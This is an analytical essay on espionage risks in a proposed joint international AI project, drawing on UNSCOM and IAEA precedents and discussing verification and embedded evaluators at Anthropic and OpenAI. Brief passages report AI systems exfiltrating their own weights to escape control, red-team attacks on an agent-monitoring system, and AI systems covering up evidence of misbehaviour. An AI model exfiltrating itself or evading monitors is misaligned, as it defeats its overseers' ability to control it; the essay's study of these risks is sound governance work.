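Supporters often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists CERN and the IAEA among the models that scholars have drawn on and often combined. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks the CERN comparison is right about cost, because the largest AI models, like particle accelerators before them, are becoming too expensive for universities and then for small countries. But he thinks it is wrong about secrecy, because rivals can share an accelerator or a space station, which have little military use, whereas advanced AI may be a vital strategic asset. He proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading Western companies,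 modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter.

The research organisation Forethought would model a joint AI project on Intelsat, which governments founded to run a global satellite communications system. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better comparison than CERN or the wartime Manhattan Project because people would use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly for commerce. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the idea into a draft treaty with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and half of the data centres. Forethought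 describes the plan as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Smaller countries also have a reason to be interested in a joint project. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent, and argues that "middle powers" should pool their resources. The latest prominent appeal for cooperation, however, would keep laboratories separate. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI asked its rivals to agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass human abilities, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

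### What staff could take

The most valuable thing in the laboratory would be the model weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them leaves the originals in place, so the owners might never notice. A government with the copy would need chips to run the model but would avoid the cost of training it. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control, while advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make.

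The harm from a stolen copy would depend on what the members had agreed to share. Belfield describes two arrangements. The project could keep the weights and let users in member countries send requests to the model, or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. Under the second, the members would already hold the weights, and the worry would be misuse, such as removing safeguards or making a copy for the army. A stolen model would also lose value over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If so, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $100 million to match two years later.

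Training methods would keep their value longer, because they help a government build the next model too. They include algorithms, the choice of data and many failed experiments. A researcher can carry much of this home in memory. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 under William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos during the war.

Staff would also know what the models could do, which tests they had failed and when the next training run would start. This is harder to learn from outside than the size of an air force. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Members of a joint project would be entitled to much of this information anyway, so spying would mean getting it sooner, getting more or passing it to an outsider.

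Finally, staff would learn who held the keys, how the guards worked and how the data centres were connected. A government could use this information to steal the weights later, sabotage a training run or seize the data centre on its own territory.

| What staff could take | How it could get out | Closest counterpart in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A single copy, possibly unnoticed | None, since no inspector could carry off a working weapons programme |
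| Training methods | Files, or the memory of anyone who did the work | Very little, because the governments that lent weapons experts mostly knew more than Iraq did |
| Knowledge of capabilities | Conversation, test results, training schedules | What Iraq still had, which inspectors were supposed to find and report |
| Security layouts | Ordinary observation by people who work there | The habits and communications of Saddam Hussein's guards |

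The security layouts resemble the Iraqi case most closely. As in Iraq, it would be nearly impossible for staff to avoid learning about them in the course of their work. An engineer who walks past the guards every morning learns their routine without trying.

### When the victims are partners

American technicians reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays to take Iraq's secrets, but a member spying on a joint AI project would be taking something the other members had paid for, and could defeat the project's purpose. Forethought wants members to stop training frontier models outside the project, partly because a project well ahead of others could pause for a few months when the work became dangerous. If one member had secretly copied the weights, it could go on training while the others kept their promise to wait. The pause would then make that member stronger without the others knowing.

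Partners could also retaliate more strongly than Iraq could. Belfield notes that American allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. A member that felt cheated could withhold equipment, money or scientists, whereas Iraq could do little except refuse to admit inspectors. This should discourage spying, but it also means that discovering a single case could end the project.

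The United States, as the largest member, would have the least to fear from being caught spying. Under Forethought's plan, it would have most of the votes and half of the data centres, so the others could hardly expel it. UNSCOM is a worrying precedent, because American officials decided that spying through it was worth the risk of discovery, and when the spying became public, UNSCOM suffered far more than the United States did.

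Some members might spy because they feared their partners would shut them out. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project their research and some of their scientists, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. A government that expected similar treatment could regard a secret copy of the weights as insurance. To guard against this, Forethought's plan includes shared shutdown switches and a way of dividing the weights among the founders, so that the United States could not simply take over once the project had succeeded.

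Belfield also mentions Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Fuchs was a refugee from Germany with British citizenship, but several of the other Soviet spies were American, so excluding foreigners would not have kept them all out. A member that vetted its partners' scientists strictly and trusted its own would have caught only some of these spies.

### Whether spying rules a joint project out

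Belfield thinks a joint project between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, would be "neither feasible nor desirable" because "the risks of espionage and model theft are very high". He is more hopeful about a project with American allies, since the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with them. He ranks an allied project below a purely national one for security, but above private companies.

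Under Belfield's plan, the data centres would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run security. That might keep China out, but it would leave the other members in roughly the position of UNSCOM's chairmen, who accepted American equipment that they could not inspect. Belfield mainly worries that adversaries will steal from the project through an ally, but the UNSCOM case suggests that the allies should also worry about spying by their host.

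Strict American rules would also make it hard to staff the project jointly. Belfield notes that many government facilities require employees to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country, and to have no close friends or relatives in hostile states. If the project applied such rules fully, hardly anyone from the other members could work there. The project would be safer from foreign spies, but the partners would have to rely on American reports of what was happening inside.

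Forethought accepts more risk. It would encourage China to join as an ordinary member, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this more likely. It concedes that more participants could make security harder, and it relies on very strong protection. The draft treaty defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-backed cyberattack. This demanding standard is aimed at intruders, but a member's spy would have authorized access. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the level of security that RAND, an American research institute, thought likely to stop insiders.

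The best argument for taking the risk is that separate laboratories have spies too. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage would make any country's lead short-lived. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wants even a project run by the United States alone to prepare for the theft of its weights, and cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states without government help. Only the additional theft that a joint project would make possible therefore counts against it. If China could steal most of what it wanted from American companies anyway, admitting Chinese scientists would add less danger than Belfield suggests. But nobody outside the intelligence services knows how much it can steal, and companies could improve their defences. A scientist working on the model every day would also learn things that a hacker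 who copied the files might not understand.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task), has a different plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt such work. Scher and colleagues reject a joint laboratory because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, whoever builds it. But a joint laboratory might copy their draft's approach to spying. The draft supports independent American and Chinese efforts to check compliance, and it gives intelligence agencies the job of helping to find the world's advanced chips. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to those chips. Scher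 and colleagues admit that these checks could leak sensitive information, and they accept that risk.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that a member's spying has a 15 percent chance of discovery each year. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from data. The chance that the spying stays secret for three years is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 percent, so the chance of discovery in that time is about 39 percent. Over ten years, it is about 80 percent.

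Let G be the value of three years of spying to the member, and C the harm it would suffer if exposed. Its expected loss is 0.39 × C, so spying is worth it for the member unless C is more than about 2.6 times G. If discovery also stopped the spying, the member would sometimes get less than the full gain, and the threshold would fall to about 2.2.

Copying the weights may take only a day. If a member copied them once, with a 15 percent total risk of exposure, it would gain on average unless the harm from exposure was more than 6.7 times the value of the copy. A government that believed the model would decide the next war might not think any penalty that large. Its partners could expel it and cut off its supply of chips, but they could not make it forget what it had learned or be sure that it had deleted the copy.

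The calculation also assumes that the spying government knows the chance of discovery, though governments can badly misjudge it. If a member thought the chance was only 5 percent a year, it would expect a 14 percent risk over three years, and only a penalty of about seven times the gain would deter it. In UNSCOM's case, American officials thought discovery unlikely, but newspapers had the story within about three years of the start of both eavesdropping operations. Those two cases might suggest a yearly chance well above 15 percent, but that estimate must be too high because the record contains only operations that somebody discovered. The chance would also change over time, as the spies grew careless or their colleagues stopped looking.

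### Ten members and one leak

If the project has ten members and each independently has a 10 percent chance of spying, the chance that none spies is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one is spying is therefore about 65 percent, even though each member is probably honest.

If the partners found a copy of the weights somewhere it should not be, an innocent member would know that one of the other nine was responsible, but not which one. Its suspicion of any particular partner would rise from 10 percent to only about 16 percent, so if it accused one at random, it would be wrong about five times in six. It could treat everyone as a suspect, which would punish mostly honest members, or do nothing, which would let the spy continue. Iraq never faced this choice, because it already regarded the United States as an enemy.

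A human spy might not be responsible for a leak. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligent system trying to escape human control might send its own source code to foreign governments. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers the possibility that a powerful model would copy its weights out of the laboratory. Even if these scenarios seem remote, a member that was spying could use them as an excuse.

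Trust based on the absence of scandal would grow more slowly than the partners might expect, and a single discovery could destroy it in a day. If every member that spied began at the start of the project and faced the same 15 percent chance of discovery each year, the chance that nobody was spying would rise from 35 percent to only 52 percent after three years without a scandal, and to about 81 percent after ten.

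The weakest part of the example is the assumption that all members are equally likely to spy. A state with a large intelligence service has more means to spy and may be more confident of getting away with it. Suppose instead that one member has a 60 percent chance of spying and the other nine have 2 percent each. The chance of at least one spy is 67 percent, almost the same as before. But if a leak occurs, there is a 90 percent chance that the large member was involved. The partners would immediately suspect it, but it is also the member they would be least able to act against. This case is more realistic for a project led by the United States, and it is closer to what happened in Iraq.

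The members' decisions would probably also influence each other, since a government that thought its partners were spying would be more inclined to spy itself. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of any spying would be only 10 percent, but any spying would involve all ten. If the members' definition of spying included private briefings like those Scott Ritter described, 10 percent would be far too low, and they would need to agree in advance on what a scientist may say at home.

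### Whether mutual watching can reassure

Spying might do less harm than this suggests, and could even help. If every member had people inside, each would probably find out if another tried to take over the project or started a secret training run. Rendall and colleagues argue that uncertainty about who has the more powerful AI makes war more likely, since two states may both believe they would win. A government that knew what its rival's models could do would have less reason to assume the worst. Belfield makes a similar point about information shared openly. A joint project would have to tell its members when a training run would take place and how much computing power it would use, so a surprise attack would be harder to prepare than in a national project. The project could also reassure adversaries by sharing some of this information with them.

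This argument holds for some kinds of knowledge but not others. A member that learns the date of a training run or the result of a safety test can become less afraid without becoming more dangerous. A member that takes the weights can become both less afraid and more dangerous, and its partners will notice only the danger. Satellites let the United States count Soviet missiles without acquiring them, but someone with enough access to examine an AI model thoroughly may also have enough access to copy it. This is a severe form of the familiar trade-off between transparency and security.

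Monitoring also has to be open to reassure both sides. A government that spies secretly and finds nothing wrong may relax, but its partner does not know that it was checked and cleared. If the partner later finds a listening device, it will probably conclude that the spy was preparing something worse. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues partly avoids this problem, because each country would know from the start that the other was checking. It also assumes that the countries do not trust each other, so discovering an ordinary checking operation would not betray any trust. The same discovery would do much more damage to a project that had promised its members confidentiality.

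The same applies to outsiders in a company's laboratory. According to The Korea Times, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Their presence can reassure competitors and the public if everyone knows who they are and what they may report. But if one of them also reports secretly to a government, the company will have good reason to show the others less.

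Some members would also be better at watching than others. The United States and China could check a great deal with their own intelligence services, but New Zealand could not. Smaller countries, which cannot afford a laboratory of their own, would gain most from a pooled one but learn least if every member did its own spying. UNSCOM's eavesdropping created the same inequality on a small scale by shutting out the Russians, Chinese and French.

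Even a spy with good access can misunderstand what they see. A spy in the laboratory might see one team copy the weights and not know that it was a routine backup. The spy's government could hardly ask for an explanation without revealing how it knew. It might then make its own copy, which the other partners could discover.

If every member ended up with the weights, nobody could use the project to dominate the rest, and some governments might find this more reassuring than any promise. But there would then be ten copies to protect instead of one, and any holder could remove the safeguards or resume training when the others wanted to stop. Forethought's *Article Series* suggests that the first project to build AGI could grow into something like a world government. Members who believed that would have the strongest reason to keep a copy and the most to fear from others doing the same.

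## Which protections a joint AI project could take from these cases

The members of a joint AI project could never be sure of recovering stolen model weights, so most useful protections have to work before a theft. Several protections from the UNSCOM and IAEA cases would fit a laboratory, but each would make the project slower, more expensive or harder to staff, and a determined government could get around any one of them.

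### Direct employment

The project could hire its researchers directly, pay them from a common budget and require them to resign from their previous ministry or company. Governments could then no longer recall them or control their promotions. UNSCOM's inspectors stayed on their governments' payrolls, while UNMOVIC gave its inspectors UN contracts.

UNMOVIC had more than two years to train new inspectors before Iraq let them in. A joint laboratory competing with private companies would not have that time, and it would probably have to match their salaries, since many of the people it needed would already work for them. Small member states might also hesitate to let their few leading scientists resign to join it, because some would not come back.

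Even a well-paid researcher on a five-year contract may expect to work for a national laboratory afterwards and want to arrive with something to offer. A government can also put pressure on researchers through their relatives at home. Hans Blix suspected that one of his own staff, despite being on a UN contract, might have handed photographs to the Americans. The rules for outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, and a joint project could similarly pay departing researchers to stay out of national AI programmes for a year or two. That would protect a particular model fairly well but training methods less well, because they stay valuable for longer.

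### Networks and monitoring equipment

American technicians reportedly hid antennas in the camera relays they installed and serviced. To prevent this, the project could buy its own network equipment, cameras and access-logging systems, and never let one member's technicians work on them alone. Two people from different countries would open a cabinet together and check its contents against a specification that every member held. A third country would pick some units at random and take them apart.

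This would be harder in an AI laboratory than in Iraq. Many firms could have supplied UNSCOM with radio relays, but very few can make advanced chips, so the project would have to buy from companies under some member's influence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research institute RAND, lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any method that relies on features inside the chips. It also lists as unsolved the problem of scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design. Until somebody solves this, the members will largely have to trust the chips, though they can search the cabinets that hold them.

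Monitoring software also has weaknesses that nobody planted. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several at Anthropic in March in the same way. A spy or an AI system could exploit such a gap without installing anything. METR wants companies to treat monitoring tools as security-critical because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. Hiring two outsiders for three weeks costs little compared with a training run, so the project could afford to repeat the exercise often.

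Joint maintenance would cost more, because a fault could leave thousands of chips idle while staff wait for a technician from a second country. Staff would be tempted to skip the rule that requires the wait. Joint maintenance would also fail to catch an engineer who has permission to make backups and makes an extra copy.

### No secrets from the head of the project

Scott Ritter says that Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, knew of something he would not discuss inside UNSCOM. A joint AI project could make its deputy directors, security chief and data-centre managers promise to tell the head about any intelligence operation they knew of that involved its staff, machines or premises. The project could then dismiss an official just for staying silent. It would only have to prove that the official knew, which is much easier than proving who ordered the operation.

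A promise by officials to tell the project's director about intelligence operations inside it would conflict with national secrecy laws. An American who told a foreign director about a classified operation could go to prison, so the members would have to agree in the founding treaty not to prosecute. A government that was prepared to spy on its partners might sign and then privately tell its officials to keep quiet. The project could instead close senior posts to anyone who still held a national security clearance, but many of the people who know how to defend a network against an intelligence service learned it while working for one. A reasonable compromise would let officials withhold the source of a warning but require them to disclose that an operation inside the project exists.

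A member might also have recruited the head, so the head would need to share such reports with a small committee from several countries. And the rule does nothing when the senior staff know as little as the head. It would not have exposed the antennas unless someone senior in UNSCOM knew about them.

### Intelligence from the members

The project would want its members' intelligence services to warn it if, for example, hackers were attacking a data centre or a foreign government had approached a researcher. UNMOVIC accepted intelligence but gave nothing in return. A joint project could not copy that rule exactly, because its members would own the project and have a right to much of its information. It could, however, require that anything it told one member's service also go to the others. Only the project's head and one officer would deal with the services. No member's intelligence officers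 would debrief the staff the way the Americans debriefed UNSCOM's inspectors in Bahrain.

Some services would send the project less intelligence, because a government may share a warning with one trusted ally but not with a body in which nine other governments have staff. Members could also misuse tips. A country that wanted a rival's best scientist out of the project would only have to report that the scientist was a spy. The Niger forgeries went unexposed for months because governments gave the IAEA only their conclusion. The project should therefore refuse to dismiss anyone without seeing the evidence, even if it sometimes kept a real spy for longer.

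A ban on private returns would not stop a service from eavesdropping on the head's telephone. The ban would constrain the host country even less if its own security service guarded the building.

### Reports with traceable copies

The IAEA's reports reach so many readers that leaks are routine. A joint AI project would also have to report to its members, above all on what its models could do and which tests they had failed. It could send those results to a few named officials in each government and leave out training methods and data-centre layouts.

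The project could also give every reader a slightly different copy of a report. If the author wrote two versions of each of ten sentences, they could be combined in 1,024 ways, enough to give 1,000 readers a unique text each. If a newspaper printed the whole report, the project could look up whose copy it was. A quotation of one of the ten sentences would narrow the list to about 500 readers, and a quotation of three would narrow it to about 125. The Associated Press quoted the IAEA's report of November 2026 at length, so the method might have worked there. The versions should differ only in wording, because governments will act on the figures.

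Marking each copy differently would mostly catch careless leakers, because a careful one would paraphrase, or compare two copies and remove whatever differed. Someone could also leak a copy stolen from another country's embassy, so a match between a leak and a marked copy should start an investigation but could not decide it. Fewer leaks would also leave the public knowing less, unless the project published a short version of its safety findings.

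### An inquiry and penalties

The UN's formal review in 1999 did not investigate the spying. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999) contains the report of Celso Amorim's panel, whose main task was to advise on how to get an effective inspection system back into Iraq. The panel chose a technical rather than a political approach, and heard briefings on monitoring, import controls, the four kinds of weapons and aerial images. Its members included Duelfer, who should have been one of the main witnesses in any investigation of the spying. Blix was still unsure in June 2000 what UNSCOM had done, so an earlier public inquiry is unlikely, though there may have been an internal one.

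Nobody with access to UNSCOM's equipment and staff publicly settled whether the antennas existed. Iran's claims about microchips in inspectors' shoes have not been publicly settled either. A joint AI project could agree in advance on a procedure for investigating such claims. A set number of members could start an inquiry, and its investigators could seize equipment, read access logs and question staff in private. They would have to publish a finding by a deadline. The accused member could give evidence but not vote or appoint an investigator.

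Penalties would have to be large enough to deter even a single quick copy of the weights. They should also take effect without a new vote, since under Forethought's plan the United States could outvote all its partners. Under the treaty, a member found to have spied could automatically lose its computing time and access to new models, and could be expelled for a second offence. This would still be a weak threat against a country that hosted many of the data centres, unless the other members held something it needed, such as part of the weights or the equipment for making chips.

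An inquiry would create new risks. Investigators would see more of the laboratory than most of its staff do, which would make them attractive recruits for intelligence services. Members could also accuse each other to delay work or learn what was in a rival's files. An inquiry needs a suspicion to start, so it would miss any spying that nobody had noticed.

### Showing compliance while revealing little

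Inspectors in Iraq were useful to spies because they had to go into sensitive places and talk to people. If machines could do more of the checking, fewer people would need such access. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, consider rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They think states could check compliance in six largely independent ways: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

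Members of a joint AI project could use these methods to show each other that they were not training a rival model at home, and the project could use them to show outsiders that it was keeping to whatever limits it had promised.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, which resembles auditing a company's books. The steps below follow that paper's outline and add the power meters from Baker and colleagues. The numbers are illustrative.

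1. Inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leaves. If there are 10,000, they can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month.
2. The operator records every job it runs, including the code, the data and the hours used. It keeps the records but can give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint does not disclose the contents, but it would no longer match if the operator changed them.
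3. The inspectors pick some of the work at random, and the operator sends it to a separate data centre that both sides trust. Chips there run it again and report only whether the result matches.
4. Power meters and other sensors give an independent estimate of how much the chips worked in total.
5. The inspectors subtract the confirmed work from the total and ask whether the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

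Suppose the operator invents 5 percent of its declared work to hide 360,000 chip-hours. If the work consists of 10,000 equal pieces and the inspectors re-run 100 of them, they have about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 100) of missing every false piece. The checks use only 1 percent of the month's computing. But if 300,000 chip-hours a month stay unexplained and a forbidden run needs 5 million, the operator could accumulate enough in 17 months. Better algorithms would shorten that time by reducing the hours a run needs, and Scher and Thiergart list such progress among the main difficulties of verification.

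The inspectors would learn how many chips there were and roughly how hard they worked, but not what the model could do or how its owner had trained it. The weak point is the data centre that both sides trust, since it would hold pieces of both sides' code and data. Scher and Thiergart call such a centre "a tall order". Whoever built it would have the same opportunity as the technicians who built UNSCOM's relays. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters of chips that both sides guard, but they note that nobody has reliable tests for code and data that an operator has designed to fool the re-run, and that nobody has yet designed suitable sensors and tamper-proof cases.

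The same idea could apply to testing a model. Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas inside chips that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. A small member could test the project's model there without holding the weights. It would also need proof that the model it tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist attacks by a well-funded government.

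They said in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they studied would need years of research. One exception was a secure processor attached to existing chips, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years. Physical inspections could start immediately, and they thought greater physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues saw a plausible solution to every problem they found, but expected that states could probably get around the methods based on chips and sensors until the technology improved substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews need much less preparation. A project founded soon would therefore have to rely mostly on people, and would face the problem UNSCOM had.

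### Why spying would stay with national services

Baker and colleagues assign espionage to national agencies. The advantages they give are that it has many precedents and that a state may be able to do it alone. An international agency would lose the second advantage because it would need its members' agreement to spy. It would also have to keep its agents' names from employees who came from the countries under observation. Similar distrust limited control of UNSCOM's eavesdropping to a few countries.

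They also note that spying is more adversarial than the other methods, that outsiders find it harder to check, and that nobody knows how well it would work. The difficulty of checking is the most serious drawback for a joint project. If one member's intelligence service says that another member is training a secret model, the rest have to take its word or see the evidence. The laboratory could examine that evidence without having to collect intelligence itself.

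A whistleblower programme could uncover some of what spies would otherwise look for. Ritter says the Australian operator confided in him in 1998. The operator had no obvious official to tell, because UNSCOM's deputy chairman was an American. A joint project could give staff a confidential route to a committee from several countries and promise them a home in another country if their own government retaliated against them. Baker and colleagues caution that how well such programmes work depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are.

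### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies are already trying something similar with outsiders. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account for its decisions in public, but some of the evidence could help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. The same reasoning would apply to a joint project.

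This was a real change from June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The new terms vary a good deal. The table below draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the statements that Mowshowitz quotes and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

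| Evaluator | Company | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, offices and roughly the systems its risk teams use, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
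| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and to staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected safety tests and past records | A report on released models only, after any redactions |

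OpenAI also signed agreements with METR and with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

The evaluators still work for their own organisations. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models. Transluce is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Anthropic, however, pays Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter.

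Goodfire's position is closer to that of UNSCOM's loaned staff. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report relaying The Information, says that Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025 and that OpenAI later discussed buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's researchers will now study OpenAI's training runs from the inside, while Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has presumably kept its small stake. Nothing suggests that the researchers will pass anything on, and OpenAI evidently thinks the risk acceptable. A joint AI project would have to judge the same kind of risk for almost everyone it hired.

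The companies control access much as a state under IAEA safeguards does. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, much as a state may refuse an inspector, and the agreed claims that limit Apollo's work resemble the "strategic points" of a routine inspection. None of the evaluators has UNSCOM's right to go wherever it likes. Anthropic compares METR's placement with the resident inspectors regulators keep in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors have a regulator's legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

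Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no evaluator could see the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such placements exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of the pledge.

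The best idea a joint project could take from these agreements is the evaluator's right to report what it could not do. Transluce will publish its requests for more access, say which ones OpenAI refused and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this reveals no technical secrets and makes a refusal embarrassing, as it is for a state when the IAEA reports that it has turned inspectors away.

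The rule on conversations with staff is a worse model. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps out rumours, but it would have stopped Ritter from publishing what the Australian operator had told him unless he could prove it some other way. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can also take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will give the committee the unredacted report. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives, but it belongs to the organisation under review. A joint project could send such disputes to people from members that were not involved in them.

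Reuters reported that both companies tried to control what evaluators could publish in order to protect their trade secrets. The same information is often needed to judge how dangerous a model is. The founders of a joint project could decide in the treaty what evaluators may publish, before they had any secrets to bargain over. If evaluators sent every member the same report, that would also help the smaller members, which could do little checking of their own.

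Those evaluators would also be worth spying on. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but the attacks happened before its staff had employee-like access at Anthropic. A joint project would have to protect its evaluators' computers as carefully as its own and decide who should supply them.
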